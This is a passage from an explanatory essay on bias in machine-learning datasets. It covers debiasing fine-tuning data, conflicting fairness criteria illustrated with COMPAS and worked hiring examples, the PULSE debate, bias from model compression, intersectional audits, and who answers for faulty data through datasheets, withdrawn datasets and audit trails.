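Training on either version of the cleaned data seems to reduce bias relative to the original model on all four standard bias tests, but training on unchanged text did better than both on three of them. The smaller models gave different mixed results. With the 1-billion-parameter Llama, for example, cleaned data did better than unchanged text on CrowS-Pairs and BBQ but not on RedditBias or HONEST.

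The cleaning did affect the job sentences. With careful swaps, the completions for stereotypically male jobs were close to balanced, while those for stereotypically female jobs became more female than with unchanged text. Görge and colleagues attribute this to swapping in only one direction, from male words to female ones.

The model began to use female words more often for both kinds of job, but its link between job and gender also weakened. The gap in the female share between the two kinds of job was 50 percentage points in the original model, 40 after fine-tuning on unchanged text and 27 after careful swaps. A benchmark that combines these effects into one number could miss the improvement.

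These experiments used only about 19 million tokens for fine-tuning, which may be too few to override what the models had learned in pretraining. The table also gives no margins of error, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

### Do early fixes last?

A developer who reduces bias in a pretrained model wants the correction to last when others fine-tune the model for new tasks. In an early study, *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2021) concluded that reducing bias before fine-tuning was promising, though challenges remained.

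Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, were more sceptical. They found that reducing bias in the pretrained model may not improve its behaviour after fine-tuning, and that choosing the fine-tuning data carefully was more promising. But pretraining limited this approach too, because simply changing how often groups and descriptions appeared together in the fine-tuning data was ineffective once a model had been pretrained.

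*How Far Can It Go?* (2023), by Tokpo and colleagues, tested counterfactual data augmentation during pretraining, among other methods. As Görge and colleagues summarise it, such methods often hid bias instead of resolving it and had little effect on later classification tasks.

These findings don't necessarily conflict with those of Yahia and colleagues, who found that bias from pretraining persists, because the studies measured different things. Yahia and colleagues gave a model the same sentence pairs before and after post-training. Steed and colleagues looked at how a model behaves on a new task, which also depends on the examples used to train it for that task. If a hiring model learns from a prejudiced manager's ratings, removing stereotypes from its pretraining text won't correct the ratings.

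Later training had a clearer benefit in one experiment on images. In *CLIP the Bias* (2024), Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested whether CLIP models favoured "man" or "woman" as a label for 8,000 varied images. Adding more training data barely reduced the imbalance, but balancing the data reduced it. Fine-tuning on balanced data worked well because the data used last had a strong influence, even when they made up only 10% of the training.

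This test measures which gender a model favours by default, not which jobs or traits it associates with each gender. The default may be easier to change than those associations. In the job sentences, Llama's average female share was 40% with unchanged text and 61% with careful swaps, but a 27-point difference between the two kinds of job remained.

### Why the cause is hard to isolate

To prove that part of a corpus causes a bias, researchers would have to train the same model with and without that part, preferably several times. Each of the small models in the 4chan experiment took up to 12 hours to train on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, using a corpus about a seventh the size of C4. Repeating the experiment with a leading commercial model would be far more expensive.

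Outsiders usually can't even look for correlations, because companies keep their corpora private. Deas and colleagues couldn't examine the training text for GPT-4o or Llama 3. A public summary of a corpus's sources wouldn't help much, because counting words requires the text itself. Yahia and colleagues could trace bias through training only because the developers of OLMo 2 and Pythia had published copies of their models from many stages. With only the finished model, an outsider can't tell whether a bias came from pretraining or from a later stage.

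Some of the text is also the output of other models. Google Patents contributed more text to C4 than any other website, and it uses machine translation to put foreign patents into English. More than a tenth of C4's patents come from offices that require a language other than English. When the original doesn't specify a gender, as in the Turkish sentences about jobs, a translation system may have to choose between "he" and "she", and the next model is then trained on that choice. A count of words in the corpus would include these choices along with those of human writers.

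Benchmarks can mislead researchers too. HONEST and CrowS-Pairs may give conflicting results for the same model because HONEST measures hurtful completions, while CrowS-Pairs compares the probabilities of prepared sentence pairs. The test may also be in the model's training data. Dodge and colleagues searched C4 for the reference answers from several text-generation tests and found between 2% and 25% of them, word for word apart from capitals and punctuation. They didn't check for bias benchmarks, but those are also public, and if the sentence pairs were in a model's pretraining data, its score may partly reflect memorization.

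## Why can a representative dataset still give unfair results?

A model can fail a reasonable test of fairness even if its training dataset has none of the faults described so far, with every group included in the right proportion and every label correct. Some of the reasons have little to do with the data.

### Why the criteria conflict

The hiring model in the opening section accepted the same share of qualified applicants from both groups, and the same share of the people it accepted from each group were qualified. Yet it accepted 20% of the unqualified applicants in group A and only 5% of those in group B. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that such a gap must appear when those first two rates are equal but the groups differ in their share of qualified people.

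Write p for that share (the group's base rate), TPR for the true positive rate, FPR for the false positive rate and PPV for precision, which statisticians call the positive predictive value. Then:

1. The model correctly selects a share p × TPR of the whole group.
2. For every correct selection it makes (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so the wrong selections are p × TPR × (1 − PPV)/PPV of the group.
3. The false positive rate compares these with the unqualified people, who are 1 − p of the group. Dividing by 1 − p gives

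FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

In group A, where p is 0.5, the false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20. In group B, where p is 0.2, it is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05. The formula has no term for training data, and its last two factors are the same for both groups, so the false positive rates must differ by a factor of four.

Chouldechova studied COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk score. Northpointe, which makes COMPAS, replied that a high-risk score was right about equally often for both groups. Chouldechova checked the records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that both sides' figures were correct. The recorded rate of reoffending was 51%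 for Black defendants and 39% for white ones. At those rates, if precision and true positive rates were equal for both groups, the formula gives a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. The actual gap was wider because COMPAS also gave high-risk scores to a larger share of the Black defendants who reoffended than of the white defendants who did.

A court could equalise false positive rates while keeping precision equal, but COMPAS would then miss about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended. Chouldechova thinks it may sometimes be better to let precision differ, for instance by setting a separate threshold for each group.

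Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that estimate a probability. They set three conditions. The score must be calibrated, so that in each group, 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 are positive cases. Positive cases must have the same average score in both groups, and so must negative cases.

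The reason these conflict fits in a few lines. If a score is calibrated, its average over a group equals the group's base rate p. Let x be the average score of the positive cases and y that of the negative cases. Then px + (1 − p)y = p, which rearranges to

y = p/(1 − p) × (1 − x).

If x and y are the same in both groups but p differs, both sides of the equation must be zero, so every positive case scores 1 and every negative case scores 0. The only exceptions are therefore perfect prediction and equal base rates. The proof also applies to a judge who estimates risks without a computer.

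Better data can still reduce the conflict. If more informative features raised the hiring model's precision and true positive rate to 95% in both groups, its false positive rates would be 5% and 1.25%. The gap between them would fall from 15 percentage points to 3.75.

### Is exact equality necessary?

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) object in *The Possibility of Fairness* that few people who use these criteria insist on exact equality. If the employer accepts gaps of up to ten percentage points, the model could select 38 qualified and 7 unqualified applicants from group A, and 17 qualified and 5 unqualified applicants from group B.

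| Measure | Group A | Group B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 38/50 = 76% | 17/20 = 85% | 9 |
| Precision | 38/45 = 84% | 17/22 = 77% | 7 |
| False positive rate | 7/50 = 14% | 5/80 = 6% | 8 |

All three gaps are now within the limit. Demographic parity still fails, since the model selects 45% of group A and 22% of group B.

Bell and colleagues counted the workable combinations of error rates on a grid and found 3,640 with no tolerance and 199,314 with a tolerance of ten points. They also looked for approximately fair selections in five real datasets. They found such selections for predicting employment in New York, for all the racial groups in the data and however many people the model was to select. They found none for one Ukrainian school examination, where 27% of rural students and 9% of urban students had the outcome in question. They also found none for another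 examination with a smaller gap, where the rates were 11% for men and 4% for women.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because Bell and colleagues used the true outcomes to search for these selections. They showed that a fair set of people exists, but a model that has only the features may be unable to find it. Their advice to select fewer people also helps partly for a trivial reason. When a model selects almost nobody, both false positive rates are close to zero, and so is the gap between them.

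Others reply that one of the conflicting criteria, equal false positive rates, deserves less weight. Suppose 100 more people from group A apply, all unqualified, and the model rejects them all. Group A's false positive rate falls from 10/50 to 10/150, or from 20% to 7%, although the model treats the original applicants as before. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) makes this point about defendants, and warns that a court could equalise false positive rates by making worse predictions for one group. The court would then jail some people by chance rather than because they were the most dangerous.

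That is a good reason not to use the false positive rate alone, but it doesn't answer the complaint of a defendant who would not have reoffended and got a high-risk score anyway. Among defendants in the COMPAS data who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk score were 2.6 times as high for Black people as for white people. Adjusting for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge reduced this to 1.7 times, so differences in criminal history explain only part of the gap.

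### Two views of the same records

All of this takes the base rates as given, but they are calculated from the labels. Chouldechova points out that police fail to identify many offenders. In 2015, US police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. The recorded reoffending rates of 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants may mean that Black defendants reoffended more often. But the same rates would be recorded if 60% of each group reoffended and police caught 85% of the Black reoffenders and 65% of the white ones. The true base rates would then be equal, so the conflict would come only from the records.

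Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, separate the qualities on which someone wants to base a decision (the "construct space") from what the records contain (the "observed space"). A college may want to admit determined students, but what it has is their answers to a questionnaire about determination. To get from one to the other, it has to make an assumption:

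- "What you see is what you get": the records reflect people's real qualities, apart from small errors, so recorded differences between groups are real.
- "We're all equal": the groups are alike in the qualities that matter, so recorded differences come from the way someone measured them.

The assumption determines which remedy is fair. Suppose one group averages 600 on an admissions test and another 550. Under the first assumption, the college should treat applicants with similar scores similarly. Under the second, it should admit the two groups at similar rates.

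Friedler and colleagues proved that each remedy works if its assumption holds, except that a yes-or-no decision can never treat all similar people similarly. Two almost identical applicants can fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

The scores alone are not enough to tell which assumption is right, since the averages would be 600 and 550 under either one. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) concludes that developers have to make an assumption about the true outcome because it usually cannot be measured. But evidence from outside the dataset sometimes helps. Obermeyer and colleagues used medical records to show that equal costs did not mean equal health, and surveys of drug use have shown that arrest records exaggerate a difference between groups.

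Both assumptions may also be partly right. At the imagined bank, half of the ten-point gap in default rates came from lower pay and half from the managers' false records. Treating the whole gap as real would keep the 50 false defaults in the bank's data, while treating none of it as real would ignore a pay gap that does make loans harder to repay.

"We're all equal" can also mean that any real differences between the groups come from bad schools or other circumstances outside their members' control, so the college should decide as if the groups didn't differ. No measurement could refute this, because it is a moral judgement about what applicants should have to answer for. *Five views on the foundations of data science* summarises Abeba Birhane's objection that people who talk of "fixing" bias assume there is a single correct answer. That is a fair criticism of any attempt to settle this judgement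 with statistics. It applies less to correcting the 50 false defaults, because the payment records do contain the right answer.

### Is bias a data problem?

People who agree that a dataset is skewed can still disagree about how much of the harm it causes. In June 2020 someone gave a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama to PULSE, research software that generates a sharp face to match a blurred one, and it produced a white man's face. Yann LeCun, then the head of AI at Facebook, wrote that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He explained that PULSE's network had learned from mostly white faces, and that the same system trained on photographs from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, replied that the harms can't be reduced to dataset bias.

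The Gradient collected the exchange. LeCun soon said he had never meant that data was the only cause of bias, and listed four others: the features, the model's architecture, its objective and the way people deploy it. He still considered data the main source in modern systems, because networks now learn their own features instead of using ones that people design. He thought the most efficient remedy was to show the network each category equally often during training. Charles Isbell, another computer scientist, worried that this view relieves designers of the duty to examine their own assumptions. Gebru objected more broadly, saying in a tutorial that VentureBeat quoted that fairness "is about society as well".

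Good evidence supports LeCun's account of PULSE itself. *Image Resolution in Black and White* reports that after PULSE's creators retrained it on a wider mix of faces, it got people's race right between 79% and 90% of the time. But LeCun's example of Senegal also counts against his conclusion. If a system turns everyone into whichever group is the majority in its training data, a representative sample would not fix the fault, because a representative sample has a majority too.

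The same data can give different results depending on the model's objective. Suppose 70% of the training faces that match a blurred patch have a skin brightness of 80 and the other 30% have a brightness of 40. A model that minimises squared error will output the mean, 68. One that minimises absolute error will output the median, 80, which doesn't reflect the darker faces at all. One that picks a matching face at random will output 40 three times in ten. El Mahdi El Mhamdi argued during the dispute that the objective matters in this way, though he expected absolute error to produce more Black faces than squared error, and in this example it does the reverse.

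### What compression does to rare cases

Hooker (2021), in *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem"*, rejects the belief that a model only reflects the bias in its dataset. Her main practical argument is that changing a model's design can be less work than collecting comprehensive data. According to *Bias in the Machine?*, she holds that repairing a dataset requires knowing in advance which attributes will cause harm and having complete labels for them, but developers rarely have that knowledge or those labels.

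Her evidence includes experiments on compression, which is a cause of learning bias in the seven-source framework. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained a network to recognise blond hair in celebrity photographs. During training, they removed 95% of its weights, the numbers it had learned. Overall accuracy fell only from 94.7% to 93.4%. The table gives the error rates before and after compression, calculated from the relative changes they published. A false positive here is a person the model wrongly labels blond.

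| Group | False positives, before | False positives, after | False negatives, before | False negatives, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 4.1% | 4.4% | 19% | 27% |
| Men | 0.9% | 1.4% | 63% | 68% |
| Younger men | 0.8% | 0.9% | 60% | 66% |
| Older men | 1.1% | 2.3% | 67% | 72% |

Blond men made up 0.85% of the training images and blond women 14%. Hooker and colleagues emphasise the false positives, which rose after compression by 50% for men, 6% for women and 102% for older men. They conclude that compression preserves a model's overall performance by making it perform worse on rare cases.

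The full results are less one-sided. False positives among men were so rare that a 50% increase meant about one more mistake per 200 photographs. False negatives rose more for women, by 8 points compared with 5 for men, and total errors rose by about a quarter for both sexes. The experiment clearly shows that a design choice can change who is affected by errors while barely changing accuracy, but it doesn't show that the smaller group always suffers most.

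It also does not separate the effect of the model from the effect of the data. Before compression, the network missed 63% of blond men, probably because its training data contained so few. Even a representative sample contains few examples of anything rare, and a smaller model has less capacity to learn them. Adding photographs of blond men and choosing a larger model might both help.

Longer training can help too. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023), a later study of the same photographs, found that it made the models both more accurate and less biased. Hooker and colleagues also used compression for auditing. They picked out the photographs on which compressed and full models disagreed. Even the full models were right about only half of these, and rare attributes were over-represented among them. An auditor could therefore use the method to find difficult cases without knowing which group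 anyone belongs to.

### Gaps between the groups that someone chose to check

A dataset can be representative only with respect to particular groups, which someone has to choose. The COMPAS records have six racial categories, for example, but Chouldechova analysed only the two largest, which cover 85% of the defendants.

A dataset that is balanced on each of two attributes can also be badly unbalanced on their combinations. Suppose a dataset contains 45 photographs of Black men, 5 of Black women, 5 of white men and 45 of white women. Half show men and half show Black people, so checking sex and race separately would not reveal that Black women and white men are underrepresented.

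The same thing can happen with a model's results. Suppose 100 qualified people apply from each of four groups:

| Qualified applicants selected | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 90/100 | 70/100 | 160/200 = 80% |
| White | 70/100 | 90/100 | 160/200 = 80% |
| Both races | 160/200 = 80% | 160/200 = 80% | 320/400 = 80% |

A hiring model can satisfy equal opportunity for sex and for race separately, yet still be less likely to select a qualified Black woman than a qualified Black man. An employer who compares selection rates among qualified applicants only by sex and only by race will not see this gap.

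An auditor who checks every combination of traits can mistake chance differences for bias, because many of the groups will be small. Two sexes, six ethnic groups and five age bands make 60 groups. Suppose a model selects people from every group with the same probability of 50%, and the auditor flags any group whose selection rate is below four-fifths of that, or 40%. A group of 20 people has a 13% probability of being flagged by chance, so the auditor would expect about eight false alarms among 60 such groups. The same rule would pass a group of 100,000 people with a selection rate of 41%, although chance could not explain a gap of nine percentage points in a group that size.

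Ferrara therefore proposes replacing the fixed threshold with a statistical test suited to the size of the group. The method also calculates the smallest gap detectable in a group of a given size, so an auditor can report when there is too little data to draw a conclusion. This prevents false alarms, but if a small group really is worse off, proving it may require more data.

The criteria also conflict more when groups are defined by a combination of traits, such as race and sex. The base rate for women is an average of the rates for Black women, white women and so on, so at least one of these rates is at or above the average and at least one is at or below it. The same is true for men. Bell and colleagues point out that the largest difference between these smaller groups is therefore at least as large as the difference between women and men, and usually larger. That leaves fewer models that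 satisfy several criteria at once.

### When a fairness constraint repairs biased data

Work on biased data can still be useful despite these limits. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) considered training data in which some of a disadvantaged group's positive examples are missing or labelled negative. They proved that training on such data can still produce the rule that is most accurate on the true data, if the model is required to satisfy equal opportunity.

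Suppose 600 people apply from group A and 200 from group B. In both groups, the best possible rule accepts half the applicants. Of those it accepts, 75% are qualified, and of those it rejects, 25% are. A prejudiced manager labels a random 40% of the qualified people in group B as unqualified.

| Group B | Labelled qualified | Labelled unqualified |
|---|---|---|
| The best rule accepts (100 people) | 45 | 55 |
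| The best rule rejects (100 people) | 15 | 85 |

Most of the people the model should accept from group B are now labelled "unqualified". Rejecting everyone in the group makes 60 errors on these labels, while the best rule makes 70, so ordinary training would produce a model that rejects the whole group.

Equal opportunity prevents this. If the model rejected everyone in group B, it would also have to reject everyone in group A, which would raise the total recorded errors to 360. The best rule makes 220 and satisfies the constraint even on the false labels. It accepts 45 of the 60 people labelled qualified in group B and 225 of the 300 in group A, which is 75% of each. The constraint therefore makes the model both fairer and more accurate on the true labels.

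A form of reweighing also works here. If each positive record from group B counts 2.3 times, the group has as many positives as negatives, and the model again accepts the right half. Equalized odds fails because the false labels give the best rule different false positive rates in the two groups (55/140 and 75/300). Demographic parity would lead to the best rule in this example, which accepts half of each group, although Blum and Stangl also call it inadequate for false labels. It fails when qualified people are missing from the data.

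When both faults occur, reweighing can fail too. Suppose group B has 100 qualified and 300 unqualified applicants, half of the qualified ones are mislabeled, and two-thirds of the unqualified ones are missing. Then 50 of the 200 applicants in the data are labeled qualified. This matches the true rate of 25%, so reweighing changes nothing. Equal opportunity still works in such cases, as long as the outcomes are not too noisy and group A is large enough.

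The proof needs strong assumptions: unlimited data, a model that can treat the groups differently, and bias that affects qualified people at random, whatever their features. In Baumann's experiments with planted bias, the false labels went instead to people near the cut-off, and thresholds for equal opportunity failed.

The proof also avoids the conflict between the criteria by assuming that the groups have equal base rates, or in effect that "we're all equal". If the best rule accepted only 20% of group B, with the same amount of noise, it would accept 43% of the qualified people in that group and 75% of those in group A, so the equal opportunity constraint would rule it out. The employer can't tell from the labels which situation it is in, but it could reassess a random sample of the group B applicants whom the manager labelled unqualified.

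## Who answers for a dataset's faults?

The employer in that example still has the applications and knows who labelled them, so it can find out what went wrong. But many datasets pass through several organisations before anyone bases a decision on them, and the people who know how the records came about may never meet the people who use them.

### One error and the people who handle it

In the imagined bank's file, 50 women who repaid their loans in full are labelled "defaulted". Suppose the bank shares the file with a data company, which combines it with the files of nine similar banks. A software firm trains a credit-scoring model on the combined records, and an online lender uses the scores to decide which applicants to accept.

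| Party | What they could know | What they could do | How the error affects them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 50 women | Each knows that she repaid, but not what the file says | Ask for a correction, if they find out | May have trouble borrowing again |
| Branch managers, whose decisions became the labels | That they sent women's accounts to collectors sooner | Give all late payers the same time | Hardly at all |
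| The bank's data staff | Which labels are false, if they check the payment records | Correct the file | The bank may lose a few good customers |
| The data company | That women at one bank have an unusually high default rate | Ask the bank why, or leave out its file | Hardly at all, unless a buyer complains |
| The software firm | That women in the combined file default more often than men | Adjust the data or the model, without knowing which labels are false | Its score is slightly less accurate |
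| The online lender | Whom it refuses, and which of its borrowers repay | Override the score or stop using it | It loses a few good customers |
| Women who apply to the lender | That the lender refused them | Complain, or apply elsewhere | Some lose a loan they would have repaid |

The women who apply to the bank for loans have the strongest reason to look for the false labels, but they have no access to the files, and the bank's data staff, who could find the labels most easily, have little reason to look.

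Combining the files also makes the error harder to notice. If the other nine banks kept accurate records, the default rate for women in the combined file would be 15.5% instead of 15%. The error would then do less harm, but nobody would see it in the totals. If managers at all ten banks had the same habit, every file would show a 20% default rate for women, and the data company would have no reason to question any of them.

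### Many hands

In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum described this difficulty in computing as the problem of "many hands". *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, which she wrote with three colleagues, sets out four levels of it. First, no single person in a company makes all the decisions about a piece of software. Second, separate groups write its parts and take some from outside. Third, each program depends on other programs. Fourth, the hardware can fail.

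Machine learning lengthens the chain of people who may be responsible for a fault. Different people may define the task, choose the data, train the model and monitor it in use, and they often repeat these steps several times. Many teams also start from a pretrained model that another company released for general use. Many people built that model too, and the company may not have said clearly which uses it suits.

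Nissenbaum drew on the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who held that people are to blame for a harm if they caused it through some fault of their own. In the lending example, neither party clearly meets both conditions. The managers caused the false labels and treated their customers unfairly, but they had no idea that a model would learn from their decisions. The software firm may be at fault for not checking the labels, but it didn't create them, so each party can blame the other with some justification.

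Nissenbaum also warned that developers excuse errors as inevitable "bugs", and statistical models make this excuse more plausible. If a skin-cancer model has an expected accuracy of 94%, its developer can count any missed cancer among the expected 6% of errors. If the lender wrongly refuses a woman a loan, that also looks like an ordinary error until someone compares error rates between groups.

Blame is hard to assign when many people are involved, but people can act before they settle who is to blame. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, argue that whoever is well placed to reduce a harm should take some responsibility for doing so, even if someone else caused it. By that standard, the bank's data staff should check the labels. Nissenbaum and her colleagues regard tracing harm through a chain of models as a solvable technical challenge.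 Solving it requires records of who did what.

### Datasheets, data statements and data cards

Attaching a standard document to a dataset can keep knowledge about it from getting lost. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, proposed a list of questions for a dataset's creators to answer. The questions cover why they made the dataset, who paid for it, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled the data, which uses suit it, and who will distribute and maintain it.

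Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements for text datasets in 2018. These include details about the speakers and annotators. If few annotators of the hate-speech collections spoke African American English, developers could have learned this from a data statement. Google's data cards are similar but can require less information than a datasheet.

A datasheet might not have exposed the bank's false defaults. The bank could truthfully answer the question about how it obtained the labels by citing its debt-collection records. Whoever filled in the form would probably not know that managers had sent women's accounts to collectors sooner. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that creators cannot foresee every use of a dataset, and that finding bias often requires demographic information they don't have. Datasheets also take time to write.

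### How fully people complete them

Creators usually describe what is in a dataset but often leave out where it came from and whom it might harm. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) examined 321 dataset cards, the descriptions that accompany datasets on the sharing site Hugging Face. About two-thirds had some content in the sections on the dataset's description and structure. Only 17% had any content on how the creators made the dataset, and only 9% had any on considerations for using it.

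A later comparison of several dataset-sharing sites, *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025), found a similar pattern. The completeness score was 0.92 out of 1 for describing individual records, but zero for analysing how the dataset might affect the people in it. Almost no creators named uses to avoid. Creators usually provided a piece of information if the site's form had a field for it, and almost never did otherwise. Adding a field for unsuitable uses would therefore be an easy improvement, though some creators might fill it with a stock phrase.

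Popular datasets have much fuller documentation than unpopular ones. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang et al., 2024) analysed 7,433 dataset cards on Hugging Face. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86.0% had cards with every suggested section filled in, compared with 7.9% of datasets that nobody had downloaded. Good documentation may attract users, or creators may write more once their datasets have users. Either way, counting every card equally overstates the problem for the datasets that people use most.

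The expectations of conferences and journals seem to matter too. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, opened a track for datasets in 2021 and encouraged authors to use datasheets or similar documents. *On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* (2024) found that 58% of the track's dataset papers from 2021 to 2023 discussed social concerns, compared with 12% of papers in journals that publish scientific datasets. Subject matter probably explains part of this difference, since many scientific datasets contain no data about people.

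By 2025 the track's authors also had to supply structured metadata. *Croissant Baker* (2026) reports that 426 of that year's 497 papers, or 86%, had a retrievable description in Croissant, a machine-readable format. Nearly all the papers without one were among the 72 that gave no public address for their data. But *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) argues that the conference's rules still mainly require descriptive information. A dataset can meet such a requirement even if no one has checked its labels.

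In the 2024 study *Machine Learning Data Practices through a Data Curation Lens*, Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues assessed quality using a 19-dimension rubric based on the standards of archivists, who have long had to explain what they keep and why. They applied it to 25 randomly chosen datasets from the NeurIPS track. Six had no datasheet or similar document. The other 19 had one, but with gaps. Some creators had dropped essential questions from the standard form, and some answers were ambiguous or impossible to verify.

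Even trained reviewers disagreed about what counted as good documentation. Three reviewers gave one dataset's discussion of long-term "reliability" no credit, partial credit and full credit respectively. Engineers call a dataset reliable if it stays available and performs consistently, while archivists mean that its records faithfully represent the facts. The archivists' meaning is closer to what someone looking for measurement bias needs to know. Disagreements fell from 32% of ratings during the reviewers' training to 7% in the last round, although the reviewers' growing experience may explain this as much as improvements to the rubric.

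These studies measure whether documentation exists and how good it looks, not whether it is true or makes models fairer. However, Bhardwaj and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Karen Boyd that found datasheets helped engineers notice and understand ethical issues in training data.

### When a withdrawn dataset stays in use

Even if the bank discovers the false defaults and corrects its file, the data company, the software firm and the lender will still have copies of the old labels or models trained on them. Some public datasets have similarly persisted in copies or trained models after their creators tried to withdraw them.

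Two of these were MS-Celeb-1M, Microsoft's collection of celebrity photographs, and DukeMTMC, which contained video of people on Duke University's campus. Both disappeared from their official websites in April 2019, after critics objected to how researchers had collected and used the images. Peng and colleagues read a sample of about a fifth of the papers that cited the datasets, and found 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives in 2020 and 73 of DukeMTMC or its derivatives. If the sample is typical, the totals for that year were roughly 270 and 365.

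The images remained easy to obtain. Two file-sharing sites still offered the whole of MS-Celeb-1M, and five derived datasets contained its images. Peng and colleagues found no remaining copy of the original DukeMTMC, but two derived datasets still contained its images. Neither withdrawal came with a clear official instruction to stop using the data. Microsoft told a journalist that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M because "the research challenge is over". One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised for breaking the university's research-ethics rules, but not through an official channel.

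Derivatives can also introduce new problems. Peng and colleagues found 41 derivatives of these two datasets and a third, Labeled Faces in the Wild. Twenty-one allowed new applications, such as recognising people who wear masks, and seven added labels, including sex, race and "attractiveness". Five were "cleaned" versions of MS-Celeb-1M with the noisy images removed. Cleaning could change a dataset's balance if the discarded images came disproportionately from one group, and a datasheet written for the original would not show this.

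Licences did little to control later use. Microsoft licensed MS-Celeb-1M only for non-commercial research, but 18 of the 21 code repositories offering models trained on it had licences that permitted commercial use. When Microsoft took the dataset down, it also removed the official copy of the licence, so new users could no longer look up the restriction.

Labeled Faces in the Wild shows how a dataset can become unsuitable without changing. When its creators released it in 2007, they promoted its variety, because earlier collections mostly contained pictures taken in laboratories. In 2019 a warning appeared on its website that the dataset covered many groups poorly and could not show that a product was fit for commercial use. By then companies had adopted it as a benchmark, supplying 41 of the 49 results added to the website after 2016, compared with 3 of the 38 from before 2014.

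Peng and colleagues recommend that creators state clearly when and why they withdraw a dataset, and specify whether its licence covers models trained on it. Conferences could require authors to check that they haven't used withdrawn data. Creators told Peng's team that this continuing work might discourage people from making datasets, since the field already undervalues it. Withdrawing a dataset can also make accountability harder, because researchers may need the data to find out what a deployed model learned from it.

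These figures come from published research up to 2020 and are weak evidence of companies' private use. The two withdrawals mainly concerned privacy and consent, but correcting biased labels would also be difficult because nobody has a complete list of the copies. Peng and colleagues checked how 38 datasets were managed and found that none had a permanent identifier for tracing copies.

### Why people neglect data work

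If the bank's data staff could prevent so much trouble, why don't they? For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021), Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, the United States and four African countries in 2020. Most worked in areas where mistakes can seriously hurt people, such as health, farming and credit.

Of these practitioners, 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which a problem with the data causes further problems later. In one case, a team built a model to predict where poachers would strike in a wildlife reserve. Patrollers disputed its predictions, and the team then learned that the model's data omitted most poaching attacks. Sending patrols to the wrong places could have left animals elsewhere less protected. Some cascades took two or three years to appear.

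Sambasivan and colleagues grouped the causes into four types:

| Cause | Practitioners affected |
|---|---|
| Conditions in the physical world differed from the training data | 54.7% |
| Developers lacked expertise in the subject | 43.4% |
| Developers and the people collecting data had conflicting incentives | 32.1% |
| Organisations documented data poorly for one another | 20.8% |

Better documentation would directly address only the last of these, which affected 11 of the 53 practitioners. Practitioners said that new models bring publications and jobs, while careful data work is slow and hard to measure. Clients were often unwilling to pay for data work. The 92% is a share of practitioners, not projects, and it comes from their own accounts, so it does not show how often data problems ruin a system.

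Regulation gives companies a reason to care about data quality, but it does not settle who should do the work. Wang, Groth and colleagues (2026), in *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do*, interviewed 14 practitioners in the European Union between April and December 2025. Ten worked with data or models, and four worked in legal and compliance roles. One data analyst said that nobody took responsibility for checking the team's procedures, because the team expected the lawyers to do it and the lawyers believed the team was doing it.

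Others could not trace data back to its source. A data scientist at a bank said that reconstructing a dataset's history would mean going through five teams and seven tools. They also spent weeks each year on a 200-page compliance report. Teams usually wrote documentation after the work was done, and some diagrammed where data had come from only when something went wrong. When a customer asked a company to delete their data, engineers could remove the main record but not its traces in derived features and trained models.

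The researchers also gave participants imaginary situations. Several said they would block a useful dataset of unclear origin until they knew more, but another admitted they might try it "just to see if it helps". One engineer said the team wanted to fix gaps in performance between groups but the business wanted the model live.

Wang, Groth and colleagues recruited fourteen people, most of them from large companies, through professional networks and events. A sample this small and selective cannot show how common these problems are. But the participants' accounts resemble those from 2020, despite coming from different countries and industries, and they suggest that legal pressure can produce reports without making anyone responsible for the data from start to finish.

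### Audit trails

A datasheet describes a dataset at one moment, usually in its creators' words. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose a running log in which any later alteration would leave a trace. At each stage, it would record technical changes along with the people who approved them:

- In pretraining, the log would list the sources of the text, their licences, the filters, the resulting version of the dataset and any exceptions that managers granted.
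- When another company chooses the model, it would record the exact version, any restrictions on use and who is responsible for the project.
- In fine-tuning, it would link the new model to a specific version of the training data, the approvals for using that data and the results of tests.

Ojewale and colleagues have published software that adds such a log to common development tools. If every company in the lending example had kept a similar log, the bank could announce that one version of its file was faulty, and the others could look up which models they had trained on it. That would solve much of the problem of copies, at least among companies that cooperate.

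An audit trail would not have revealed the false defaults, because nobody who knew about the managers' habit would have recorded it. Protection against tampering shows that nobody changed an entry later, but the entry could still be false or the log incomplete. Someone outside the company would still need the power to demand the log, decide whether an approval was reasonable and impose a penalty.

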